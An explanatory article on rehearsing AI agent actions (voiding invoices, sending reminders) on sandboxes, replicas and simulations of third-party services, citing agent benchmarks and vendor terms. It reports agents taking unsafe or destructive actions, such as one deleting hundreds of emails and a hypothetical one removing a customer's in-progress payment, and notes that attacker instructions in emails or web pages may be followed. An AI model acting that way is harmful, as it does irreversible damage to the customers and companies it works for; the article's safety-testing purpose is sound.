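# Testing AI agent actions on copies of third-party services, and why complete copies are rarely possible

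## What it means to test an agent on a copy

Testing an AI agent on a copy means letting the agent act on a stand-in for a live service and then examining the results. The stand-in is also called a shadow environment or a mirror. It accepts the same requests as the live service, but no customer receives its emails and no real account changes. Software companies have tested changes to their own programs this way for decades. Such testing is more urgent for agents because they act with little supervision, but it is also harder because many of the systems they act on belong to someone else.

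### Agents, tool calls and services

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets the model act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in which an agent system consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The notice concerns agents that can affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent. When NIST launched a standards initiative for agents, it observed that they can already work for hours on their own and manage emails and calendars.

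A tool is an operation that the model may request, such as searching for an invoice or sending an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the procedure. The developer gives the model a schema for each tool, which states what the tool is for and what arguments it takes. The model replies with a structured request: the name of a tool and the arguments, for instance an invoice number. The developer's software carries out the operation and returns the result, and the model reads the result and either requests another tool or finishes. This exchange is a tool call. The model never runs anything itself, and it receives only the schema and the result, never the code in between. A developer can therefore point the same tool at a live service or at a stand-in while the model's side of the exchange stays the same. (A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's own servers, where the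 developer has no such switch.)

A business tool usually works through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. The program that accepts the requests is often software as a service, an application that a vendor runs on its own machines and rents out over the internet. Under the definition in NIST's *Software as a Service (SaaS)*, the customer doesn't control the servers, the storage or the application's capabilities, except possibly some configuration settings. Each customer has a tenant, a separate account on the shared service. The customer can set rules inside that tenant but cannot run a second copy of the application elsewhere.

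### Forty overdue invoices

Suppose a company asks its agent to clear 40 overdue invoices. The agent must void the 12 that are duplicates in an accounting service and email reminders for the other 28. When the agent voids an invoice or sends a reminder, a customer database updates the customer's record and may start a workflow of its own, such as alerting a salesperson. Outside vendors run the accounting and email services.

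The agent starts with reads, listing the overdue invoices, comparing amounts and dates to find the duplicates, and looking up addresses. If it reads the wrong record, it can usually read again. It then makes 40 writes, and a mistake in one of these can be permanent. *Void an invoice*, a page in the payments company Stripe's documentation, states that voiding a finalized invoice is irreversible. Nobody can recall a reminder that has reached a customer who owes nothing, either.

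Such mistakes do happen. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for office agents, cites an agent that deleted hundreds of emails after its safety instructions were lost when its conversation history was compressed. In the benchmark's experiments, which used stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and three other services, agents with full guidance took unsafe actions at rates of 7% to 33%. The models date from early 2026 and many of the tasks contained deliberate traps, so these rates don't predict how agents would behave in ordinary office work. Still, given these results, few people would want to run the same experiment on a live mailbox.

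Agents also have more and more tools that can change other systems. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 public agent tools into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent). The share of action tools in total use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from download counts for a subset of the tools, so these figures reflect what developers install and may differ from what agents call. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser, drove the growth. This makes tests on copies harder to plan, because an agent with a browser can reach services that nobody thought to copy.

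All the tools in that study follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the prevailing standard for connecting agents to outside systems. The standard lets a tool's author mark whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeated call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. According to a post by Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool without marks counts as the worst case on all four. Voiding an invoice is destructive. Sending a reminder destroys nothing, but an agent that retries after a slow response can still do harm by sending the customer a second one. The marks are only hints, and a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Reading can also be risky, because an email or a web page may contain an attacker's instructions, which the model may follow. To alter records or send data out, however, the attacker also needs a tool that can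 do it.

### A service as a function

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, another benchmark for agents that use office software, describe an API as a function:

f : (r, S) → (S′, O)

The service takes a request r and its current state S, and produces a new state S′ and an output O. The state is everything the service has stored at that moment, including records, permissions, queues and timers. A write changes the state, while a pure read leaves it unchanged, so S′ = S.

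Two customers can send the same request about identical records and get different results, because each has set up the service differently. Pysklo and colleagues have no separate term for this. Adding one, the configuration c, gives:

f : (r, S, c) → (S′, O)

Configuration covers the rules, workflows and access policies that a customer has chosen. It is also stored data and could count as part of S, but keeping it separate is useful because a tester can fill an account with forty invented invoices in minutes and still lack the approval rule that an administrator added last spring.

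*Void an invoice*, from the billing company Chargebee, illustrates each term. Here r contains the invoice's identifier and, optionally, a comment and reason code. Whether the request succeeds depends on S. The invoice must be posted, due or unpaid, and no payment linked to it may have succeeded or be in progress. A company can also configure Chargebee to require a reason code or to create a credit note with every void. In another billing API, described in Root Platform's *Void an invoice*, the error code shows whether state or configuration blocked the request. The API returns error 409 if a linked payment has already gone to the bank and error 403 if the organization has not enabled invoicing.

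The new state S′ differs from S in more than the invoice's status. Chargebee also restores any promotional credits to the customer's balance and detaches the usage records behind the invoice. These are side effects, changes the agent didn't ask for. The output O contains the invoice and any credit note, but not the customer's new balance. An agent sees only r and O, so it would need a reason to make another read to learn the new balance.

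An action in one service can also have side effects in others. Many services send webhooks, automatic messages that notify other systems of an event. Hearn's *New Webhook event* announces one at the software company Payaca that notifies connected systems when someone voids an invoice. In the invoice example, a message like this would trigger the customer database. That database has its own function, state and configuration, and the accounting service's reply to the agent might not include what happens there.

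The function also gives a precise sense to the idea of a good copy. Write f̂ for the function that the copy computes, and R* for the set of requests that matter. Pysklo and colleagues call the two equivalent over R* if

f̂(r, S) = f(r, S) for every r in R* and every state S.

The equality must also hold for the customer's own configuration, c. They do not attempt equivalence over all possible requests, which they consider hard to achieve and unnecessary. Fidelity, the closeness of a copy to the live service, therefore depends on what the copy is for. A copy that handles only listing and voiding could serve the invoice agent well.

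That definition has two weaknesses when the copy is used to rehearse real work. First, the benchmark's designers could write down R* because they chose the tasks, but an agent picks its own requests, and an unexpected error may lead it to use a part of the API that nobody copied. Second, Pysklo and colleagues leave out notifications and other internal effects, reasoning that the agent cannot see them. That is reasonable for scoring agents, but a company about to void twelve invoices cares who will be notified.

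### Four kinds of shadow environment

Shadow environments differ in whose code computes the response and whose data that code works on.

| Kind | Code that computes the response | Data it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor sandbox | The vendor's own | Test data in a separate account |
| Replica | A re-implementation by someone without the vendor's code | Records that the builder supplies |
| Fork | The running system's own | A copy of the system's actual state |
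| Simulation | None of the service's; a language model writes the response | Whatever the model invents or keeps track of |

*The World Has No Staging Environment*, a 2026 commentary on tianpan.co, describes a vendor sandbox as "the vendor's own code, run against disposable state". The company in the example would open a test account with its accounting vendor, enter 40 made-up invoices and run the agent on them. The function f is close to the real one, but the state is artificial and the configuration is whatever somebody has set up in the test account.

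A replica reconstructs the functions of the service it copies. The company StrongDM built replicas of the login manager Okta, the task tracker Jira, Slack and three Google services. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the company's engineers work from the published API and odd cases they have observed, then compare the replica with the live service until they stop finding differences. Li and colleagues built replicas that each have their own database, so deleting a record removes it and later searches don't find it.

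A fork is a copy of a running system's code, configuration and actual state that then develops separately from the original. Making one requires access to all three, so the company could fork its customer database if it runs it on its own servers, but not the accounting service it rents.

In a simulation, a language model called a tool simulator replaces the service's code. It reads each request and invents a response that the service might have given. *Gecko* (2026) uses one component to check the call's arguments, another to generate the response, and a third to maintain an estimate of the state so that later responses can reflect earlier writes. Both f and S are guesses in a simulation, though they may be good ones.

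Real set-ups mix these kinds. The start-up Arga Labs offers test environments that redeploy only the services a developer has changed, send other internal traffic to production, and use replicas for outside services such as Stripe and Slack. One option reads from the production database and sends all writes to a temporary one. Unless later reads reflect those writes, an agent that voids an invoice and then looks it up will find it unchanged.

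### From staging servers to agents

Testing an agent on a copy grew out of the staging server, a second installation of a company's own application where developers try out a release before users get it. The guiding rule, stated in The Twelve-Factor App's *Dev/prod parity*, is to keep development, staging and production as similar as possible. Increment's *Center stage* says staging can replicate everything except user behaviour and traffic loads. That is plausible if a team runs most of what its program depends on, but much less so if the program depends on third-party services.

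Staging also leaves out the actions that matter most here. In the example code in Real Python's *staging environment*, the staging copy holds back irreversible effects such as charges, outbound email and webhooks to third parties. This is sensible for a web shop, where developers mainly want to check the pages and the logic. But the invoice agent's job is largely to send email and make changes in third-party systems, so a conventional staging server would test the steps around those actions but not the actions themselves.

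Mirroring traffic is another way to make tests more realistic. Istio is a program that routes traffic between services, and *Mirroring*, part of its documentation, describes sending a copy of live requests to a second version of a service. Istio also calls this "shadowing", though it copies the traffic, not the system that receives it. Istio noted in a post on the technique that the system ignores the second version's responses.

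An agent cannot ignore responses, because it uses each one to decide what to do next. If π stands for the agent's way of choosing, its next request is

rₜ₊₁ = π(task, r₁, O₁, …, rₜ, Oₜ).

A false response from the stand-in affects every later decision the agent makes. Suppose the stand-in returns "ok" for all twelve voids, but in the live service one of the duplicate invoices has a payment in progress, so the request fails. Chargebee instructs users to remove the payment before voiding such an invoice, and an agent that has read the documentation may therefore remove a payment that a customer is in the middle of making. The test would not show this step, because the agent had no reason to take it there. A stand-in that wrongly refuses a void can also lead the agent to try a workaround that it would never try in the live service.

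An agent tested with made-up "ok" responses may well take the same path as in production if the live service would also have answered "ok" with the same details. The tianpan.co commentary therefore goes a little too far when it concludes that such a test follows a path that cannot occur in production. But nobody can tell from the test alone which of the made-up responses match what the live service would have returned.

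Inconsistency can mislead an agent even when each response looks right by itself. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes this problem in SynthAgent, an earlier system that simulates APIs with a language model. To keep repeated runs stable, SynthAgent stores the response to each call and returns it whenever the call is repeated, even if a write has since changed the data. If an invoice agent looked up a duplicate invoice, voided it, and looked it up again, it would still see the invoice listed as overdue. It might then void the invoice again, or give up and email the customer a reminder for a debt that no longer exists.

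## Why a complete copy is usually out of reach

A complete copy would avoid false responses like these because it would run the live service's code with the same state and the customer's own configuration. Testers can make such a copy of some systems, but nobody outside the vendor can do so for most of the services that office agents use. The reasons include contract terms and the impossibility of copying replies that customers haven't written yet. How much a gap in the copy matters depends on what the agent does, so a tester should begin by listing everything the agent's tools access.

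### An inventory of what each tool touches

For every tool, the tester asks what it reads, what it writes, what it triggers and what leaves the service. The vendor's API documentation usually answers the first two questions. Triggers are harder to find because a request doesn't show what it will set off. According to tianpan.co, creating an invoice in the accounting program QuickBooks may send the customer an email, and changing the stage of a deal in a sales database may start ten automations. The tester can look for triggers in the account's rules and workflow settings, or make the request once in a test account and read the log of changes. The account's list of webhooks and connected applications shows much of what leaves the service.

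The tester then marks each item as copyable, partly copyable, or not copyable. The tester can reproduce a copyable item exactly. With a partly copyable item, the tester can reproduce its state at one moment, or its usual behavior, but can't be sure that the live service will match. An item is not copyable if the outcome arises somewhere that no test environment can contain.

The table below does this for the invoice agent. It assumes that the company runs its customer database on its own servers.

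| Tool or system | Question | Item | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| List invoices | Reads | Invoice numbers, amounts and due dates | Copyable through the API |
| Void an invoice | Reads | Status of the invoice and of any linked payment | Partly: a payment can change status after the copy |
| Void an invoice | Writes | Invoice status, restored credits, detached usage records | Copyable, once the tester knows of them |
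| Void an invoice | Triggers | The company's own rules, such as a compulsory reason code | Partly: an administrator can read them but may also change them |
| Void an invoice | Leaves the service | Webhook to the customer database | Copyable, since the company runs the receiving system |
| Send a reminder | Reads | Customer's address and earlier messages | Partly: old messages are hard to load into a test mailbox |
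| Send a reminder | Writes | Message in the sent folder | Copyable |
| Send a reminder | Triggers | Follow-up timers, handling of bounced mail | Partly: the vendor's code is closed |
| Send a reminder | Leaves the service | Delivery, and the customer's reply | Not copyable |
| Customer database | Writes | Customer's record | Copyable |
| Customer database | Triggers | Workflow that alerts a salesperson | Copyable |
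| Customer database | Leaves the service | What the salesperson does next | Not copyable |

The company can therefore rehearse almost everything about a void, but it can rehearse a reminder only up to the moment of sending. tianpan.co recommends a shorter inventory that lists where each tool that writes can be rehearsed. Tools that can't be rehearsed anywhere go on the list of real risks. This is quicker, but one answer per tool may not be enough. For example, the company can't rehearse a reminder's delivery, but it can still use a copy to check that the agent picks the right 28 customers and writes the right amounts.

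### State and code that the vendor holds

A customer can export only the data that the vendor makes available, and only as fast as the vendor permits. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non marketplace apps* (2025) limits apps distributed outside Slack's marketplace to one request per minute and 15 messages per request when they read conversation history. The stated purpose is to stop unvetted apps from extracting conversations in bulk. At that rate, an app could read 21,600 messages a day, so it would need more than six weeks to copy a channel history of a million messages, and people would keep adding new messages during that time.

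The obstacle here is permission, and Slack makes some exceptions. Marketplace apps keep their old rate limits, and Slack (2025) says that internal apps customers built before 29 May 2025 do too. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) also describes a change to Slack's API terms that prohibits bulk exports, persistent copies and the use of the data in large language models. Rehearsing an agent's actions on a copied workspace would seem to involve all three.

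Other vendors give customers a right to their data, but that right may not cover all of a service's state. Under Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), customers have 30 days after their contract ends to request an export of their "Customer Data", defined as information submitted by or for the customer. That definition does not obviously include the timers and queues that the service creates.

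Loading state into a test account can be as hard as getting it out. *SpecOps* (2026), a framework for testing agents in real applications, had only one function for filling a test mailbox. It sends a new email from a fixed domain, so the testers couldn't choose the sender's domain or the timestamp. They instead made the names, dates and content of each email fit the scenario, and found that this was enough to test a wide range of features. This would work less well for the invoice agent, because a search for messages from a customer's own address, or from before the due date, would return nothing.

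The vendor's code is a separate obstacle. The same Salesforce agreement prohibits customers from copying any part, feature or function of a service, and from reverse engineering it except where the law permits. It also prohibits mirroring, with an exception for internal business purposes that may cover only "framing", or showing the service inside another web page. Another term bars customers from accessing a service to monitor its functionality, which might affect a tester who sends requests to the live service only to compare its responses with a replica's. Salesforce's API terms do allow developers to build and test applications that work with its services, so testing an agent is a much safer use than rebuilding the service. Other vendors' contracts may differ.

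A service can in principle be copied without access to its code. Pysklo and colleagues argue that everything needed for a replica is public: the types of records, what each operation does, the format of responses and the error conditions. The evidence partly supports this. When Li and colleagues compared their five replicas with real accounts, they found and fixed 11 recurring classes of bug and documented 65 peculiarities of the real APIs. Public documentation had evidently not been enough, but comparison with the live service supplied much of the missing information. StrongDM now describes cloning a service in this way as routine. The remaining obstacles are labour and permission, at least for behaviour that is the same for every customer.

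### Configuration that differs by customer

Much of a business service's behaviour is not the same for every customer. Nearly all the researchers behind Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, work at ServiceNow, whose platform companies use to manage IT requests, equipment and staff accounts. They write the effect of an action as

sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, c),

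which is close to the function f in the previous section, with the action a as the request and a probability in place of a single certain result. Administrators keep changing the configuration c, so the same action can have a new effect next month even if the vendor hasn't touched the platform.

Some effects follow from the structure of the database alone, as when every new user record starts out as active. Others follow from a chain of rules. If someone sets an incident to top priority, for instance, the system may assign it to a technician, start a timer, send a notification and create an escalation record. A tester who knows the structure and the rules can predict both kinds of effect. Other effects depend on the order in which the platform runs the rules. Two rules may write different values to the same field, which then keeps the value from the rule that finishes last. Nair and colleagues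 conclude that such outcomes can't be recovered in full from the configuration, because they depend partly on the internal workings of the platform.

Configuration is easier to copy than code in one respect, because rules and workflows are stored as records that an administrator can often read. A tester without the same access rights can't see them, though. Copied rules also need the vendor's engine to run them in the same order as the original, and the copy needs regular updates because it goes out of date whenever the administrator makes an edit.

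### World of Workflows

The benchmark *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, January 2026) provides the best evidence that hidden configuration can make an agent fail. It uses a ServiceNow developer instance, a free test environment that the vendor fills with invented data. It contains over 4,000 business rules, which respond immediately to database changes, and 55 active workflows, which carry out longer processes across several tables. An agent acts through 108 tools and normally sees only their responses.

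One example involves two workflows. The first runs whenever someone assigns an asset, such as a laptop, to a user. If the user then has more than three assets, it lowers the user's security clearance by one level. The second runs whenever a clearance changes, and removes any assets that require a higher clearance than the user now has.

Suppose user X has clearance level 3 and already holds three assets, and the agent must assign two more, D and E, which both require level 3.

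1. The agent assigns D, and the response reports success.
2. X now has four assets, so the first workflow lowers X's clearance to level 2.
3. The change in clearance starts the second workflow, which takes away every asset that requires level 3. That includes D, the asset the agent has just assigned.
4. The agent, which still believes that X has level 3, assigns E. The response again reports success, although company policy forbids giving an asset to a user whose clearance is too low.

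The policy exists only as an instruction to the agent, so the platform doesn't block the last step. Gupta and colleagues defend this design by arguing that companies often have rules that are too costly or too temporary to build into the system. Every call in the sequence was valid, and every response was accurate in what it reported. The agent could have discovered the problem by looking up X's clearance again before the second assignment, but the first response gave it no reason to.

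The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, the agent must complete a job of about 13 actions without breaking any of ten policies. In another 50, it must identify which policy a finished sequence of actions broke and which action was responsible. The other 134 test whether models can predict the changes that actions cause, or infer the actions from the changes, and the models did poorly at both.

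Gupta and colleagues ran the 50 jobs twice to find out how much the hidden changes mattered, once with the agent seeing only tool responses and once with it also seeing the audit log. The log lists each changed field with its table, old value and new value, including changes made by workflows.

| Model | Job completed: responses only | Job completed: with audit log | Completed with no policy broken: responses only | Completed with no policy broken: with audit log |
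|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

Gupta and colleagues say this increased task success by up to seven times. That figure fits only the stricter measure, which counts jobs completed without breaking a policy. On that measure, GPT-5.1 went from one job in fifty to seven in fifty, and Sonnet 4.5 improved by a slightly larger factor, from two to fifteen. Completion with or without a broken policy never doubled. The log helped more on the tasks about finished sequences, where GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 42%.

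Seeing every side effect in the log helped the agents a good deal, but the best model still failed on 70% of the jobs by the stricter measure. The models lost track of records that changed several times, and none of them recognised the jobs that the policies made impossible. Reading the logs also roughly doubled the cost of a job for Sonnet 4.5, from $1.79 to $3.60.

These percentages don't show how often ordinary office work sets off a harmful cascade, because experts studied the hidden workflows and designed the actions to trigger them, and because all the jobs are variations on ten templates from one platform. The models tested are also about a year old. In October 2026, Gao, Guo and colleagues tried four newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, on 20 of the jobs (*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, 2026). Without extra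 help, the agents completed only 20% to 35% of them safely. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, but the jobs clearly remained difficult for better models.

Gao and colleagues also showed that testers can find hidden rules by experiment. A second agent looked for unexplained changes in earlier runs, proposed a rule to explain each one, and tested it in a fresh sandbox. Of the 54 rules and effects it recorded for the four models, 49 were fully correct and five left out some of the conditions. With these rules and a program that checked every action against policy, agents completed 65% to 80% of the jobs safely, compared with 25% to 50% with the program alone. But the experiments required a test environment that already contained the hidden workflows. A company whose workflows exist only in its live account would have to experiment there.

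The example of user X shows that a replica needs more than correct responses. A replica without the two workflows would return the same two reports of success as the real platform, but it would leave X with five assets and clearance level 3. The tester would then approve a plan that fails when it runs live.

### Effects in other companies' systems

The two clearance workflows at least stay inside one platform. When an effect passes to another company, the tester would also need a copy of that company's system, and then of any system it notifies. Builders of test environments usually don't reproduce effects beyond the first system. The imitation web applications in *CUA-Gym* (2026) make no outbound network calls. Where the original application would process a payment, share something with another account or send a push notification, the imitation has a stub, which is code that always returns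 the same prepared result. Li and colleagues run each of their five replicas as a separate process that shares no state with the others.

Such separation makes tests repeatable, and it does less harm when the agent itself carries information from one service to the next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) includes a job that spans a customer database, an accounting application and a ticketing application. The agent has to create a company as a customer in the accounting application, then record two invoices, a payment and a journal entry for it. If it fills in a person's name along with the company's, the form creates an individual customer instead, and all the later records attach to the wrong kind of customer. Separate copies can reveal this error if the agent works through all of them in a single test, but they can't show a message that one service would have sent directly to another.

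Overcoming this obstacle would require permission and coordination from the other companies. If the bank and the email provider both offered linked test environments, the invoice agent's tester could follow a payment or a message further than is possible today. Without them, the tester can still record whatever would have left the service, such as the text and recipient of each reminder, and check it by hand.

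### Other users, timers and people who reply

The function f describes a service in which nothing happens except the agent's requests. In a live account, colleagues edit records, customers pay and timers run out while the agent is working. Writing e for all these outside events, the state develops as

Sₜ₊₁ = F(rₜ, eₜ, Sₜ, cₜ).

A copy made on Monday contains Monday's state and configuration, S₀ and c₀, but not Tuesday's events. If a customer starts to pay one of the twelve duplicate invoices on Tuesday morning, voiding it on the live service may fail even though the rehearsal succeeded. No amount of access or money can remove this limit, because a copy can't include events that haven't happened yet.

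Recorded events from an earlier period only partly solve the problem, because the people in the recording were reacting to what they saw at the time. They might have acted differently if the agent had already voided an invoice or sent a reminder. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for testing customer-service agents, uses invented events instead. A program that simulates the business system receives a starting state and a schedule of events, and only this program can change the state. A tester of the invoice agent could schedule a payment just before or during the sixth void and see whether the agent handles it. This tests how the agent responds to events the tester has thought of, but doesn't show which of them will occur.

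People who reply are the most unpredictable part of e. *CARE* assigns them to a second simulator, which has the customer's goal and initial knowledge and reacts only to signals that the customer could observe. The agent doesn't have access to the customer's goal, and neither simulator has access to the criteria for passing. The company could use this setup to find out what its agent does when a customer answers that the invoice was paid last week, but not to find out which of the 28 customers will say so.

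The replies matter less for some purposes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT by having them write the next response in old conversations. In preliminary experiments, simulating several further turns with the user did not meaningfully improve the estimates. But these were rates across a very large number of conversations, where individual differences tend to average out. A company about to email 28 particular customers can't rely on that averaging.

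### Size and cost

A realistic business system may have thousands of tables, and a small action can cause many changes across them. Gupta and colleagues print part of the log for one update to an incident. It lists 88 changed fields in four tables, 78 of them in newly created entries. They had left out the platform's internal tables, where some actions cause hundreds more changes. A complete replica would have to reproduce all these changes, including those to records that no user ever looks at.

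Even a company that owns most of the systems involved may find a complete copy impractical. In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues simulated the coding agents that OpenAI's own employees use. A typical session can include hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, repositories and network services. They judged that reconstructing the exact external state can be "practically infeasible", while letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test was meant to predict. They drew the roughly 120,000 sessions in the experiment from traffic for which they had the full state of the code, and a language model filled in much of what was still missing.

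The cost of building replicas is the obstacle most likely to shrink, because coding agents now do much of the work. However, a lower cost won't remove a contractual ban on copying, and a replica built before the live run still won't include a payment that arrives during it.

### When a complete copy is possible

Each obstacle corresponds to a condition that a system must meet.

| Obstacle | Kind | Condition for a complete copy |
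|---|---|---|
| State that can't be exported in full | Permission | The tester can read out all state, including queues and timers, and load it elsewhere |
| Closed code | Permission; money for a replica | The tester can run the same code, in the same version |
| Configuration that differs and changes | Permission and upkeep | The copy includes the configuration as it stands when the test begins |
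| Effects in other companies' systems | Permission and coordination | All effects stay inside the copied system, or the copy includes every system they reach |
| Timers and other users | Principle | Nothing else changes the state during the live run, or the tester knows in advance what will |
| People who reply | Principle | Nobody's reaction affects the result |
| Size and cost | Money | The tester can afford to store the copy and reset it after each run |

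The company runs its own customer database, so the database meets the conditions on state, code and configuration. It also meets the condition on other users if the company pauses other work in the database during both the rehearsal and the live run. The rented accounting and email services fail the first two conditions, and email also fails the condition on replies. Public blockchains are an exception among systems that outsiders run, because anyone can obtain their code and state.

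The ServiceNow instance behind *World of Workflows* is an intermediate case. It runs the vendor's own code, and the testers can clear the data from each job before starting the next. They have this control because the account doesn't belong to a working company, which also means it contains no real company's rules or records.

### Whether a complete copy is necessary

The main objection is that a tester doesn't need a complete copy. Pysklo and colleagues needed only 108 API operations across four services, because they matched only the requests that their tasks use. The invoice agent might need fewer than ten. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which describes a system that generates test environments for agents, goes further and argues that the code behind an interface doesn't matter for evaluation. On this view, an agent that sends a correct request to an imitation of Gmail has shown the same skill as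 one that sends it to the real Gmail. The system's imitation services also return errors on a quarter of calls, to test whether the agent can recover.

That is reasonable for measuring an agent's skill, but not for rehearsing a particular job. In the example of user X, the agent used the interface correctly, and the harm came entirely from what lay behind it. *ClawEnvKit* lists API changes over time and complicated login procedures as the main remaining differences between imitation and real services. For a rehearsal, hidden workflows are another main difference.

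A more careful version of the objection does succeed. A tester has to copy the behaviour that a task touches, directly or indirectly. To find it, the tester starts with the requests the agent is likely to make and the fields they read or write. The tester then adds every rule that runs when one of those fields changes, along with the fields that rule reads or writes, and repeats this step until nothing new appears.

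For user X, the tester starts with the field that records who holds an asset. A change to that field triggers the first workflow, which counts the user's assets and sets the user's clearance. The change in clearance triggers the second workflow, which compares the clearance with the level each asset requires and then changes who holds the asset. That field is already on the tester's list, so the search ends, as long as no other rule responds to the same fields. The system has 55 workflows and thousands of tables, but a copy with only these two workflows and a handful of fields would have exposed the failure.

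This only works if the tester can find the rules, either by reading the configuration or by experimenting as Gao and colleagues did. It also assumes that the agent makes only the expected requests. If the agent makes a different one, the copy should stop the test and report that the operation is missing, since returning a false "ok" would hide the gap. The tester can then add the operation and whatever it triggers, and rerun the test.

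## Using the test environments vendors provide

A vendor sandbox runs the vendor's own code, so it reproduces behaviour that the tester doesn't know about and spares them much of the search for hidden rules. This usually makes a good sandbox the most faithful stand-in available. The vendor also offers it for testing, so using it doesn't breach contractual bans on copying the service.

In Stripe, for example, new and changed records may not appear in search results immediately, according to the company's *Testing use cases*. An agent that creates a customer, searches for it and finds nothing may create a duplicate. A replica built on one simple database would probably return the new customer at once, so the test would miss the mistake. James Northard, a developer writing on the blog of Intuit, which makes QuickBooks, says the Canadian version of QuickBooks often returned account names in French,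 which his team hadn't expected from working with the American version.

A sandbox gives the same results as the live service only if the test account's state and configuration match the live account's on everything the request depends on. Vendors also switch off some features in their sandboxes, so the same request can give a different result even when the accounts match. Salesforce's technical guide, *Sandboxes* (2025), has several pages of exceptions, although the company's marketing page, *What is a Sandbox Environment?*, describes a sandbox as "a replica of your production environment".

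### A checklist for judging a sandbox

The vendor's documentation answers some of the questions below. A short experiment can settle most of the others.

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Does the sandbox copy records, or only configuration? | Look up a known customer and a known rule |
| How old is the copy? | Compare its date with the latest configuration change in the live account |
| Do automations run? | Make a change that should set one off, and look for the effect |
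| Do webhooks fire, and where do they go? | Void a test invoice and watch the receiving system |
| Does email leave the sandbox? | Send a message to an address you own |
| Can the tester move time forward? | Advance past a due date and see whether the invoice changes |
| Do rate limits and error codes match? | Void the same invoice twice and compare the error with one from the live logs |
| Does the agent have the same permissions and API version? | Compare the two accounts' settings |
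| Can the tester restore the starting state? | Reset, then count the records |

tianpan.co suggests that companies ask about data, webhooks, rate limits and copied configuration before they buy a service at all. It is easy to overlook permissions. Salesforce recommends giving developers wider permissions in a sandbox if their tasks require it. If an agent runs under such an account, the test won't show the refusals that it would meet in the live one.

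The next table lists what several vendors provide. It draws on the Salesforce guide, ServiceNow's *Definitions* (2025), Stripe's *Sandbox settings*, Intuit's *Sandbox FAQ* and Google's terms for development domains.

| Environment | What it copies from the live account | Main limit | Starting afresh | Outgoing email by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Developer | Configuration | 200 MB of data | Refresh every day | System messages only |
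| Salesforce Developer Pro | Configuration | 1 GB of data | Refresh every day | System messages only |
| Salesforce Partial Copy | Configuration, sample of records | 5 GB of data | Refresh every 5 days | System messages only |
| Salesforce Full | Configuration, nearly all records | Same storage as live | Refresh every 29 days | System messages only |
| ServiceNow clone | Configuration and records, except excluded tables | Disk space on the receiving instance | Clone again from a backup | Off |
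| Stripe sandbox | Most settings, no records | Five sandboxes | Delete test data or create a new sandbox | No automatic email to customers |
| QuickBooks sandbox | Nothing; US version has 141 invented transactions | Ten sandboxes, valid for two years | Delete all data | On, up to 40 messages a day |
| Google Workspace development domain | Nothing | Testing use only | Delete records yourself | On, with real delivery |

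### What the copy contains

All four types of Salesforce sandbox include the company's own configuration, so even the smallest has the approval rules its administrators have added. Companies pay mainly for copied records. Salesforce's *Sandbox Pricing* sets the price of a Full sandbox at 30% of what a company spends on other applicable Salesforce products, and the price of a Partial Copy at 20%. Copied records also bring the personal data of the company's customers into the test account.

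Even a Full sandbox leaves out archived activities, the history of administrators' changes and the contents of "Big Objects", which are tables for very large data sets. It also omits internal messages and the history of changed fields unless the tester asks for them. Copied records keep their identifiers, so a list of invoice numbers from the live account still works in the sandbox. But new records get separate identifiers in each account, so testers can't replay a sequence of requests unchanged on the live service if it refers to records the agent created during the test.

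ServiceNow customers can clone a live instance onto another of their instances. ServiceNow takes the data from the latest daily backup, which could be up to 36 hours old according to its documentation for an earlier release. By default the clone excludes logs, audit records, notifications, licence usage and workflow contexts (the records of workflows in progress). A request that is waiting for a manager's approval in the live instance may therefore have no workflow behind it in the clone. ServiceNow points out that excluding a table doesn't exclude the records elsewhere that refer to it, so an agent may also run into broken links that don't exist in the live instance. The missing audit records are less of a problem because an excluded table normally starts empty but still works, so the audit log can record what the agent changes during the test.

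Stripe copies most settings into a sandbox but leaves out some that matter for an agent, including billing automations (such as a rule that acts when an invoice becomes overdue) and all settings for Radar, its fraud filter. If the live account already emails customers about overdue invoices, an agent that sends its own reminders will contact them twice, and the tester won't see this in the sandbox without recreating the automation there.

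Stripe and Salesforce don't update existing sandboxes when the live account changes, so a tester should check for configuration changes just before each important test.

### Repeating a test

An agent may act differently each time it gets the same task, so one successful run is weak evidence. tianpan.co describes a benchmark in which agents' reliability fell sharply when they had to repeat the same task eight times. A tester has to wait 29 days between refreshes of a Salesforce Full sandbox, so eight runs in one sandbox, each starting from a new refresh, would take at least 203 days. A Developer sandbox can be refreshed daily but comes without records.

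Other vendors let the tester wipe the data at any time, with some complications. Testers can't use a Stripe sandbox during the deletion, and they have to delete usage meters by hand. A test card can also carry over state from one test to the next, so Stripe advises using a different card for each independent scenario. In QuickBooks, deletion removes the sample company's records, which the tester can't restore in that sandbox. ServiceNow can undo a clone within 24 hours, but this restores what the receiving instance held before the clone, not the clone's starting state.

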